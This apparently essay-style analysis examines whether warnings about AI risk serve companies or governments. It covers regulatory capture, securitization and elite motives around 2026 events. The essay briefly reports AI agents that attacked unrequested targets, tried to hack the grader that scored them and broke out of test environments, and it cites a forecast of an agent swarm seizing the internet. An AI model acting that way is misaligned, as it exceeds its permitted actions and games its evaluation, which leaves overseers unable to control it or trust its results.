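# AI Risk as a Tool of Elites: The Claim, Its Rivals, and Its Effect on Concern About AI

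## What the warnings say and why people suspect them

Since 2023, researchers, company heads and some politicians have warned in public that artificial intelligence could do enormous harm, up to the extinction of humanity. Some of the loudest warnings come from people who build and sell the technology. Many listeners have concluded that the warnings are a tool for companies to gain money and market position or for governments to gain political control (the tool claim). Opponents of this claim answer that many people with nothing to sell give the same warnings, and that a danger can be real no matter who warns of it.

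"Elites" in this dispute means the people who run AI companies, governments and international bodies, and the wealthy funders around them. In the autumn of 2026, the people named most often were Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models), Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and President Donald Trump. They disagree with one another about AI, sometimes sharply. A professor, or an employee who quits an AI company, is not an elite in this sense, but suspicious listeners often assume they speak for one.

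### Four kinds of danger

Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against what people want and that nobody can stop. The example most often cited in 2026 is that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) described how the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly out of line with its makers' wishes, could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

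Misuse is harm that people do with AI systems that work as their users intend. The standard example is a terrorist who uses a chatbot to help grow a dangerous virus. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) linked preventing misuse to the safeguards that developers build and test, and preventing loss of control to how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

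Power concentration here means a few people, firms or states using AI to gain lasting control over others. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Quartz described as millions of AI systems, smarter than Nobel laureates, working in perfect coordination. A company or government with sole command of these systems could outplan any court, rival or electorate that might check it, even if none of the systems malfunctioned.

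Present harms are those AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance, fraud and lost work. One example is police arresting the wrong man because face-recognition software matched his photograph to a suspect's.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It is a level of severity that loss of control, misuse and power concentration could each reach in extreme cases. Arguments about AI often go wrong because one person warns of runaway systems and another replies with a point about surveillance or monopoly, which may be correct but doesn't address the warning.

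### From the pause letter to September 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. That May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the methods behind modern AI. Hinton had just left Google to speak about the danger. The tool claim has been hard to reconcile with the list of signatories ever since, because it includes people who don't run AI companies as well as people who do.

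Amodei did not favor a pause at that time. In 2026 he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones, and compared the idea to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By January 2026 his tone had darkened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed the 38-page essay in which he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would damage civilization unless people intervened quickly and well. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

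On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune.

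Some of Anthropic's own staff largely agreed with Coxon. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems want what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei: "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

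On 12 September Amodei published his call to slow how fast companies improve their models, with a plan that ranges from outside evaluators in each company to agreements between governments. Altman agreed the same evening, and Musk wrote that Amodei was right. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called it a rare moment of agreement between competing laboratories. Musk's agreement was odder still because only days before he had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op", as the Chinese commentary *阿莫迪的响指* ("Amodei's finger-snap"; 凤凰网, 2026) recalled.

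Other elites immediately took the opposite side. On 14 September, Trump called Huang, who was on stage at an industry event in Los Angeles and put him on speaker. Trump told the audience that talk of AI escaping control was a hoax and that China would be happiest if America slowed down. Huang advised AI developers to "Run as fast as you can," a remark that Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quoted from the Guardian.

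### Why the timing made people suspicious

On 4 September, four days before Coxon's posts, people familiar with Anthropic's plans said the company would start marketing its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public, in mid-October at the earliest. The sale would close days before the US midterm elections, according to the Reuters report in Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026). Some investors discussed a valuation of $2 trillion. Within nine days, the public heard that Anthropic was about to ask investors for a very large sum, that one of its researchers had quit in alarm, and that its chief executive wanted the whole industry to slow down. The sale went ahead in November and raised $81.3 billion, the most in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history*.

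*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), a rebuttal of the tool claim, lists the motives that people suspect behind the warnings: to advertise AI, by implying that a product powerful enough to kill everyone can handle office work; to draw news coverage away from nearer harms; and to persuade lawmakers to restrict AI to a few big firms. The last is a form of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they are meant to restrain. The Associated Press noted the first suspicion in its report on Coxon, along with his denial that his fears were a "marketing stunt".

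凤凰网 pointed out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown by about $17 billion between April and May 2026, by $13 billion the next month and by only $5 billion the month after, so the call to slow the industry came just as the company's own growth was slowing. Le Recul's *Anthropic veut ralentir l'IA* (2026) stressed that Amodei wanted an exemption from competition law, which the leading firms would need to agree on a pace. It also reported that a public relations agency was placing Coxon's interviews the day after he resigned, although he said he had worked with nobody. Even if that is right, it is not evidence that the former employer he was attacking arranged the interviews.

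The companies' conduct probably hurt the credibility of the warnings more than their timing did. People who have watched a company loosen its promises have some reason to discount its next expression of concern. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) notes in its account of the resignation that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. 虎嗅网's *五个男人的一台“AI末日”戏* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title describes the affair as a doomsday play with a cast of five men, reports that OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024 and later cut the word "safely" from its mission statement.

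The timing is weak evidence of self-interest, because the summer's break-outs and Coxon's resignation also explain why Amodei wrote in September. Self-interest can also be used to explain opposite choices. 虎嗅网 read Amodei's warning as a way to raise Anthropic's share price, and Altman's as an excuse for OpenAI, which was losing money, to put off selling shares. If warning of danger fits both a company that wants to sell shares and one that does not, the warning is weak evidence of either motive. Amodei repeated his call at the end of November, when Anthropic already had the money from its share sale. That is only slight evidence of his sincerity, since a listed company still has reason to care about its share price.

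### Sincere, profitable, true

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing three questions: whether the person giving a warning believes it, whether that person gains from it, and whether it is true. Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Evidence of sincerity comes from what people said before they had anything to gain, and from what they gave up. Evidence of benefit comes from money, law and market share. Evidence about whether the warning is true has to come from studying AI systems.

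There is fairly good evidence that Amodei believes the warning he gave in September 2026. Alexander cites the record of a long debate about how to handle the risk of superintelligence, which Amodei took part in in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei feared an arms race between AI companies. Amodei can't have invented beliefs that old for the share sale, though the sale could have affected when and how he voiced them. He also stood to gain from the warning, because a reputation for caution helps a company that sells itself as the careful one, and he wrote openly that coordinated pacing would allow more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Neither his sincerity nor his potential gain settles whether a swarm of agents could soon seize the internet. His forecast has a date, so it should be clearer by September 2027 whether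 he was right.

So the same warning can be sincere and profitable without our knowing whether it is true. Coxon's was not profitable, since he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars when he left.

A commentary on 虎嗅网 shows how easily people confuse why someone gives a warning with whether the warning is true. It assigned a motive to everyone who called for a slowdown, then concluded that talk of doomsday looks more like a marketing tool than a danger. But it also assigned motives to the other side: a slowdown would leave Huang with unsold chips, and Trump faced an election with voters angry about data centers raising electricity prices. If a motive were enough to refute a claim, AI would be neither dangerous nor safe. 凤凰网 handled this better. It suggested that rivals might suddenly agree to slow down because the danger is real or because the leaders want to make their lead permanent.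 It added that the cruelest possibility is that both explanations are right.

The motives behind a warning should matter only when others cannot inspect the evidence for it. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their own unreleased models, and outsiders often have to take their word for it. In those cases, it is reasonable to trust a company less if it stands to gain from the warning.

### How researchers have sorted the views

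*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) divides the competing accounts of AI risk into three groups and analyzes one manifesto from each. The first group warns of existential risk and is represented by a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects misaligned superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants a worldwide "off switch". The second group, the accelerationists, want AI built as fast as possible and regard regulation as the enemy. Their text is the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen. The third group consists of critical scholars who put present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and exploited labor first, and its text is the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

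They compared the texts on the future each hopes for, its picture of society, its idea of what science is for, and how much it thinks people can still change. On the last point they found an unexpected likeness. Each text treats the future as more or less settled unless the world adopts that text's own remedy, whether global control, free markets or organizing from below. I

n part that may come from the choice of material, since people write manifestos to create urgency, and a single text is a thin sample of a whole camp.

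The tool claim has no group in this scheme because Oldenburg and Papyshev sorted people by what they think AI will do, and the tool claim is about the people who talk about AI. It appears in more than one camp. Andreessen's manifesto treats caution as an ideology hostile to progress, while DAIR, as Oldenburg and Papyshev read it, sees the panic about extinction as a distraction from real harms. The journalist Albergotti (2026), who belongs to neither camp, made a similar complaint in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, writing that people who blindly believe the warnings will miss economic and social upheaval. Oldenburg and Papyshev also left open whether such stories reach policymakers through lobbying, the press or some other route, while people who make the tool claim say they know how it happens.

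Once suspicion of the speakers comes in, four views need comparing:

- AI companies profit from fear of AI. Their leaders exaggerate the danger, on this view, because it advertises the product, attracts investors and invites rules that small competitors can't afford to follow.

People naturally treat their proposals as lobbying. Some people fear regulators more than AI. They think governments use fear of AI to gain control, since it gives officials and international bodies a reason to license, monitor or take over a technology that people would otherwise use freely.

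Some people would rather leave AI in many hands. Others think powerful institutions are the main danger, because AI will mostly do what its owners want and they worry about who those owners are and how little anyone can do to stop them. Still others think the danger lies in the AI itself. In their view, systems more capable than people may pursue aims that nobody chose, and their makers' good intentions would not make them safe.

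A person can hold several of these claims at once. The first two are about why people give warnings and the other two are about where the harm will come from, so someone can consistently think that Amodei gains from his warning and that he is right. Even the MIRI text, the purest statement of danger from the AI itself, says that whoever controls a superintelligence would briefly have immense power before the system became the real center of power.

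## The view that AI companies profit from fear of AI

Critics suspect AI companies of using fear to advertise their products, to distract lawmakers from present harms, and to bring in rules that only rich companies can afford to follow. They often don't distinguish these aims, although the last two conflict, because weak rules would help a company escape the law but wouldn't shut out its rivals. The accusation is easier to test when critics say which aim they mean.

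### Danger as advertising

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, describes AI as a hugely expensive technology with a speculative business model. He argues that the companies can earn their money back only if people adopt AI in nearly every part of life that involves thinking, and that people will do that only if they believe it is very good. He writes, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," so a warning that AI might kill everyone also implies that it is very good.

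This view doesn't require anyone to lie. Serazio accepts that the risks may be real, and he calls the warnings part of the sales pitch "intentional or not". He also points out that the 2023 pause letter raised much the same alarm before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars. One would expect that sequence if alarm attracts money, but also if the models simply got better, since better models would both attract investors and worry researchers.

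The technology critic Marx (2026) is harsher in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*. Marx argues that stories of escaping agents bring the companies press coverage and impress investors, while the greater threat is the environmental damage the companies cause.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) offers a scholarly version of this view, which explains why a distant danger might hold investors' attention longer than an ordinary promise. Most hype is short-lived, because the product arrives and disappoints people. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* uses "deep hype" for promises about the transformation of civilization at some undefined date, which nobody can check now. Its main case is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Belsunces Gonçalves adds that investors who present themselves as guardians of humanity's survival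 can make extreme risk-taking look like a moral duty. He works from statements and documents by the industry's leaders, so he can show how such talk might keep money coming, but he does not measure whether any investor paid more because of it. His description also fits vague promises better than it fits Amodei's forecast of September 2026, which put the appearance of a dangerous swarm of agents six to twelve months away.

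The argument seems more plausible for investors than for customers. An investor is betting on large future profits and may like hearing that the technology has no limits. A business that wants software to handle its accounts has little reason to like hearing that related AI models broke out of a test and attacked strangers. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI gives some support to this doubt, since he found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold subscriptions, some of it would probably appear in the companies' advertisements.

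If warnings about danger work as advertising, investors should pay more, or customers sign up faster, after a company describes its models as dangerous than after ordinary product news. Companies should issue more warnings shortly before they raise funds. They should also prefer to publicize failures that suggest power, such as a model hacking its way out of a test, over failures that suggest only carelessness. Falling sales or share prices after a warning would count against the argument, especially if the company kept issuing warnings.

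### Danger as a diversion

In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence against smoking. They decided to call for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates automated decision-making, tells this story in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* to show how strange the AI companies' conduct is. He argues that AI executives play up a danger that does not yet exist and get the same result as the tobacco companies, which played down a real one.

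Kayser-Bril says that in early 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. He argues that rules on those problems threatened the companies' profits, and that talk of extinction made the problems look small and the companies look like the only people able to control what they had made. He notes that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission document from 2021 listed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, repeated the extinction warning that Altman and Amodei had signed. By his account, she praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States seconds later, and some months after that she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

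He says executives may have agreed on the plan in a secret meeting, but more likely they noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

The evidence is mostly about timing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the 2021 document and von der Leyen's speech, and they could have changed officials' lists of risks without any help from executives. Kayser-Bril also stresses that no executive who signed the pause letter actually paused. That looks bad for Musk, but a company that stopped alone would have fallen behind its competitors without making anyone safer, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed that letter. Kayser-Bril's comparison with other industries also weakens his case. He writes that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophe, always minimized its risks. If no earlier industry profited by exaggerating how deadly its product was, it should take more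 evidence than usual to show that this one did.

In *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?*, written for Foreign Policy In Focus, Ahmadzai (2026) argues that phrases such as "AI going rogue" divert blame for a company's failure onto its machine. He compares this with the legal practice of treating corporations as persons, which he traces back to the East India Company. He says that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the laboratories dwelt on how independently the model had acted, when he would have liked them to discuss flawed protocols, overambitious goals, unchecked competition and secrecy.

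Ahmadzai is right that people chose to build the system and decided how to test it and what to connect it to. But a model that escapes because of a flawed protocol has still escaped, so one can hold the company fully responsible and also worry that the next model will be harder to contain.

If the diversion argument is right, rules on bias, surveillance or work will stall as warnings of extinction spread. The companies that issue the warnings will fight those rules while welcoming voluntary promises about distant dangers. People who hear about extinction will also come to care less about present harms. Researchers can test this last prediction by experiment.

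### Danger as a barrier to rivals

The idea that fear leads to rules which protect large companies has the most developed theory behind it. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the Chicago economist Stigler challenged the assumption that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates "primarily for its benefit". This idea became known as "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

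Stigler started from the fact that the state can coerce people and companies cannot. An industry could ask the state for money, but new companies would enter to share it, so keeping them out is worth more. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to seek control over who may enter. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Trucking regulators received more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year, while the number of licensed carriers kept shrinking.

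Voters put up with this because a small group of producers has a lot at stake and can organize, while the losses are spread across so many consumers that each loses too little to bother. ProMarket (2021) traces this step in the argument to the economist Mancur Olson.

Stigler himself qualified his theory by noting that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government limited oil imports, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8 percent. A legislature that regulates AI may likewise favor startups, whatever the big companies want.

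Later economists have also softened his conclusion, and a critic on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. As Conversable Economist (2022) describes it, the economist Sam Peltzman's version is more useful here because in it a rule can benefit both the public and large firms. Large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, and their costs led many smaller banks to leave the business.

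Yandle explained how people who want such rules for good reasons end up on the same side as people who want them for profit. In the 1970s he reviewed proposed federal regulations for the Council on Wage and Price Stability. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to cut costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. In 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, his *Bootleggers and Baptists* compared this to laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers support them because illegal liquor sells better when legal sellers are closed. He thought such alliances do best where there is a real public concern to address, and his theory does not imply that the Baptists are wrong about alcohol.

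Fortune (2023) reported that Marc Andreessen applied the "Baptists and bootleggers" comparison to AI on a podcast sponsored by his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believe AI is dangerous, and the bootleggers are companies that would profit if regulation shielded them from competition.

An example with invented figures shows how the profit would arise. Suppose a law requires every developer of general AI models to pay for outside testing, security audits and legal reports, which cost $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. Before the law takes effect, both developers below keep 20 percent of their revenue as profit.

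| | Large laboratory | Small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $25 million |
| Profit before the law | $4 billion | $5 million |
| Cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
| Result after the law | $3.98 billion profit | $15 million loss |

The large laboratory loses half a percent of its profit, while the small one has to close unless investors cover its losses. At a 20% margin, a developer needs $100 million in revenue ($20 million divided by 0.2) to break even.

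The large laboratory could even profit from the law. If small developers close and customers who spent $600 million with them move to the large laboratory, it earns $120 million in extra profit, compared with the $20 million it paid. It gains overall if more than $100 million of spending moves, which is only half a percent of its revenue.

The details of the law can remove this advantage. If it exempts developers with revenue below $500 million, the small laboratory pays nothing, and the large one pays $20 million and gains no customers. If the law charges everyone 0.1 percent of revenue, the large laboratory still pays $20 million but the small one pays $25,000. Even a $20 million cost for every developer would add only 2 percent to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion to train a model, so it would not protect Anthropic from OpenAI or Google. It would mostly hurt small developers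 and people who give their models away.

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor in AI startups, has made that complaint for years. He is concerned with open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. A developer that gives a model away may have little revenue to cover a fixed cost, and can't recall the model if a license requires it. Ng told an Australian newspaper in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they’re creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He called mandatory licensing of AI a "colossally dumb idea". The next month, he urged governments in *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023) not to stifle open source with regulation. That December, he told senators that fears of catastrophe were "vastly overhyped" (*Written Statement of Andrew Ng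 Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, 2023).

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", made the same argument about Anthropic. On 14 October 2025 he accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Amodei rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

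Sacks's post made an accusation without naming any law or any startup that a law had harmed. To support it, he would need to show that Anthropic backed particular state laws and that those laws cost small developers more than they could bear. Clark's essay does not show either of these things.

By September 2026 Sacks had left that post and chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. When Amodei and Altman called for a slowdown, he told them to go ahead and slow down, since their own companies were the frontier. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return, telling them to stop asking for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to stop demanding an approval process that would override product liability. That week he also publicly called the reaction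 "a panic" (CBS News, 2026, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

The cartel charge deserves more attention than the charge of orchestration. Members of a cartel profit by competing less with one another, so they could gain even from a law that exempted every small developer. An agreement on the pace of development might let the leading companies spend less while keeping their positions. Albergotti (2026) suggests such a motive in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, saying that a race that costs billions may be a poor sales pitch. In *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) thinks Anthropic can't afford to lose its place in an effective oligopoly unless its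 revenue keeps accelerating. Both suggestions are plausible, but genuine alarm about AI would also explain such an agreement.

If companies use fear to keep out rivals, they should lobby for binding, expensive rules and oppose exemptions for small developers. After such rules pass, small and open developers should lose ground. A company that warns of catastrophe and then works to weaken binding rules would count against this argument, though it might still fit the claim about diversion. Critics who switch between the two whenever the evidence contradicts one make the tool claim impossible to refute.

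### Donor-funded staff in Washington

Critics also need to explain how fear reaches lawmakers. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, summarizes an October 2023 Politico report on one route. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators who worked most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation each had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI, and his fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such staff.

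The money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, who count as elites here because they are wealthy funders. Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical expertise and helps place them for a year or two. Horizon received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's other foundation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

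Critics cited by Politico feared that the network would steer Congress toward long-term risks and away from immediate rules that would restrain technology firms, which is the diversion argument. Blumenthal's licensing plan makes the barrier argument relevant too. The network did have ties to the industry through Open Philanthropy, an early backer of OpenAI. But according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Horizon set out to help lawmakers, who had struggled to keep up with social media and were likely to struggle again with AI. Somebody had to explain the technology to them, and the companies already had lobbyists for that. According to Lazzaro, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

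This is good evidence that donors worried about extinction bought access to people who write laws, but much weaker evidence that AI companies profited. In Yandle's terms, the donors look more like Baptists than bootleggers, though very wealthy ones, and the fellow from OpenAI shows that the two groups can be closely connected. Determining whether the companies gained would require comparing what the fellows' offices proposed with what the companies wanted.

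### The same premise, opposite policies

Left-wing critics and pro-industry investors largely agree that large AI companies use fear to get the rules they want. The subtitle of Ahmadzai's article accuses corporations of orchestrating a panic to invite regulation that protects "power structures rather than the public". An essay by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) says that safety groups talk about protecting the public, but that their work often helps entrench incumbent companies.

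People who hold this view want opposite responses to it. Common Dreams' *The Swarm of Corporate Executives Is the AI Threat* (2026) calls for independent oversight, stronger safeguards and a confrontation with corporate power. *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), an investor's statement for the Senate forum where Ng spoke, warns that doomsday predictions would lead to misguided regulation and stifle innovation. Ng wants lawmakers to restrict harmful uses of AI but leave its development alone. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), he backs a White House proposal to override state laws that limit AI development. He says oil companies spread fear of nuclear power and so held back a cleaner source of energy, and he sees a similar danger with AI.

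Ng and Kayser-Bril even disagree about which fears the industry's opponents and allies are spreading. Kayser-Bril thinks talk of extinction has pushed present harms off the agenda. Ng thinks the extinction message has largely failed with the public, and that campaigners have turned to warfare, the environment, lost jobs and harm to children because those messages work better. They can't both be right about the general public, although talk of extinction could still have distracted lawmakers.

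People can agree that large companies have corrupted the rules and still disagree about whether to write better rules or have fewer of them. That choice depends on how much harm AI would do without regulation. The investors also have a financial stake in it. Andreessen Horowitz says it built its political program to stand up for "builders and innovators", and it makes money when such people succeed.

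Sacks's preference for product liability falls between the two camps, since it makes a company pay for harm but doesn't require it to get permission first. Constantin notes that Europe has already decided to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from 9 December 2026. Liability could work well for fraud or a faulty diagnosis, but it would do much less to deter a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

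### Sincere, and still not to be believed

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, distrusts the people who give the warnings but rejects the idea that the warnings are just marketing. Two days after Coxon resigned, Karpf (2026) wrote in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that the industry's insiders really do think they may be about to end humanity. He treats the new round of hype their warnings produce as a byproduct.

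He gives a social explanation for their belief. He says nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalists, an online community that grew up around methods for thinking more clearly. In his account, their careers, fortunes and love lives are tied to this community, and they have talked each other into extreme conclusions. He calls them ideologues with almost unlimited resources rather than impartial experts.

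This is a reason to give less weight to how many of them agree, since people who learned a belief from each other aren't independent witnesses, but it is a poor reason to dismiss what they have observed. Karpf also overstates how closed the group is. Hinton and Bengio, for example, built their careers in academic research on neural networks, well away from the Rationalist community.

His argument about who should be in charge is stronger. He argues that people who think they are unusually rational will want to regulate themselves, or at least write the agreement that governments enforce. Each company also believes that humanity's fate depends on its getting there first. So he expects them to drop any promise that becomes inconvenient, and Anthropic's removal of its pledge to halt development fits this. His argument doesn't depend on the warnings being false, because relying on such promises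 is even more reckless if the danger is real.

Karpf doesn't trust the Trump administration to regulate AI either. He would have favored strong federal rules under a President Kamala Harris, but thinks the current government has neither the competence nor the independence to write them. He would rather slow the industry through local fights over data centers, and change who holds power in it after the financial bubble bursts, as he expects it to. Local fights would slow cautious and reckless developers alike, but not those who build in other countries.

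## The view that governments use fear of AI to gain control

Some critics worry less about the companies that build AI than about the governments that would restrain them. For these critics, the elites who use AI risk as a tool are officials and international bodies. In their account, a government declares an emergency, takes powers that people would normally refuse it, and keeps them after the emergency ends. An essay in New Humanist adds that when the fear fades, people see the damage and wonder how they let themselves be so frightened.

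Good evidence supports the claim that emergency powers outlast the emergency. In 1973 a US Senate committee found that four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of March 1933. Together they let the president use about 470 special legal provisions. Congress later required presidents to renew each emergency every year, and renewal became routine. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency in November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage. The hostages came home in January 1981, but his successors were still renewing the emergency four decades later. In France, the state of emergency that followed the Paris attacks of November 2015 lasted almost two years and ended only after parliament had written several of its powers into ordinary law.

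In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economist Robert Higgs drew on American wars and depressions to argue that government works like a ratchet, growing in a crisis and then shrinking only part of the way back. Some powers do lapse. The US national emergency over Covid ended in April 2023, and most orders closing shops and schools ended well before that.

Government powers over AI might be unusually hard to take back. In the Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, Roger Bate argues that a state acting to prevent a catastrophe gets little feedback. Officials can call their failures necessary, shift the burden onto others and keep secrets in the name of security. Extinction adds a further problem, because a prevented extinction looks the same as one that was never going to happen. An official who licensed AI models for twenty years without a disaster could credit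 the licenses, and nobody could prove otherwise.

### How calling something a threat creates power

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, is the main statement of securitization theory. In their account, an issue becomes a matter of security when a speaker convinces an audience that something precious will be destroyed unless the public allows measures outside the normal rules. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, where people bargain, vote and go to court, and the government can act quickly, secretly or by force.

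In securitization theory, the speaker who declares a threat is the "securitizing actor", and the thing under threat is the "referent object", which is often a state but can be a nation, a species or the climate. The speaker's claim is a "securitizing move". It becomes securitization only when the audience accepts it, which is more likely if the speaker has authority and the threat resembles things people already fear.

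The 2023 statement on extinction fits this description well. Its signatories had authority, presented humanity as the thing under threat, and compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But they didn't ask for any exceptional power. Amodei did in September 2026, when he asked for a narrow exemption from competition law. His attempt failed with an important audience two days later, when Trump called talk of runaway AI a hoax.

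Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde deliberately left aside whether a threat is real. An approaching asteroid and an imaginary conspiracy could go through the same process. Someone who shows that warnings about AI are securitizing moves has therefore learned something about the politics they might lead to, but not whether AI is dangerous. The three generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, because emergency measures escape debate. Rita Floyd partly disagrees. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she argues that securitization can be just if, among other conditions, the threat is real and the response is proportionate, so on her view we have to study the danger itself.

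The theory also applies to people who want AI built faster. Those who say "China will win if we slow down" cite a terrible threat as a reason to override the usual caution, so anyone who distrusts emergency powers should be suspicious of that argument too.

### Antichrist or Armageddon

Peter Thiel makes the most elaborate form of the argument. He co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells surveillance and data-analysis software to governments. He lectured on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September 2025, in Rome in March 2026 and in Nashville that autumn. *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* (Smiley, 2026) reports that guards in Nashville made the audience give up notebooks, pens and Bibles.

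In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who rules the world shortly before it ends. Thiel isn't sure how literally to take this. In an October 2024 interview for the Hoover Institution, he said the Antichrist could be a final dictator, a recurring type of person such as Nero or Napoleon, or a system such as communism. In each case the aim is a single world state. He uses Armageddon, the final battle, as shorthand for catastrophe from nuclear weapons, disease or AI.

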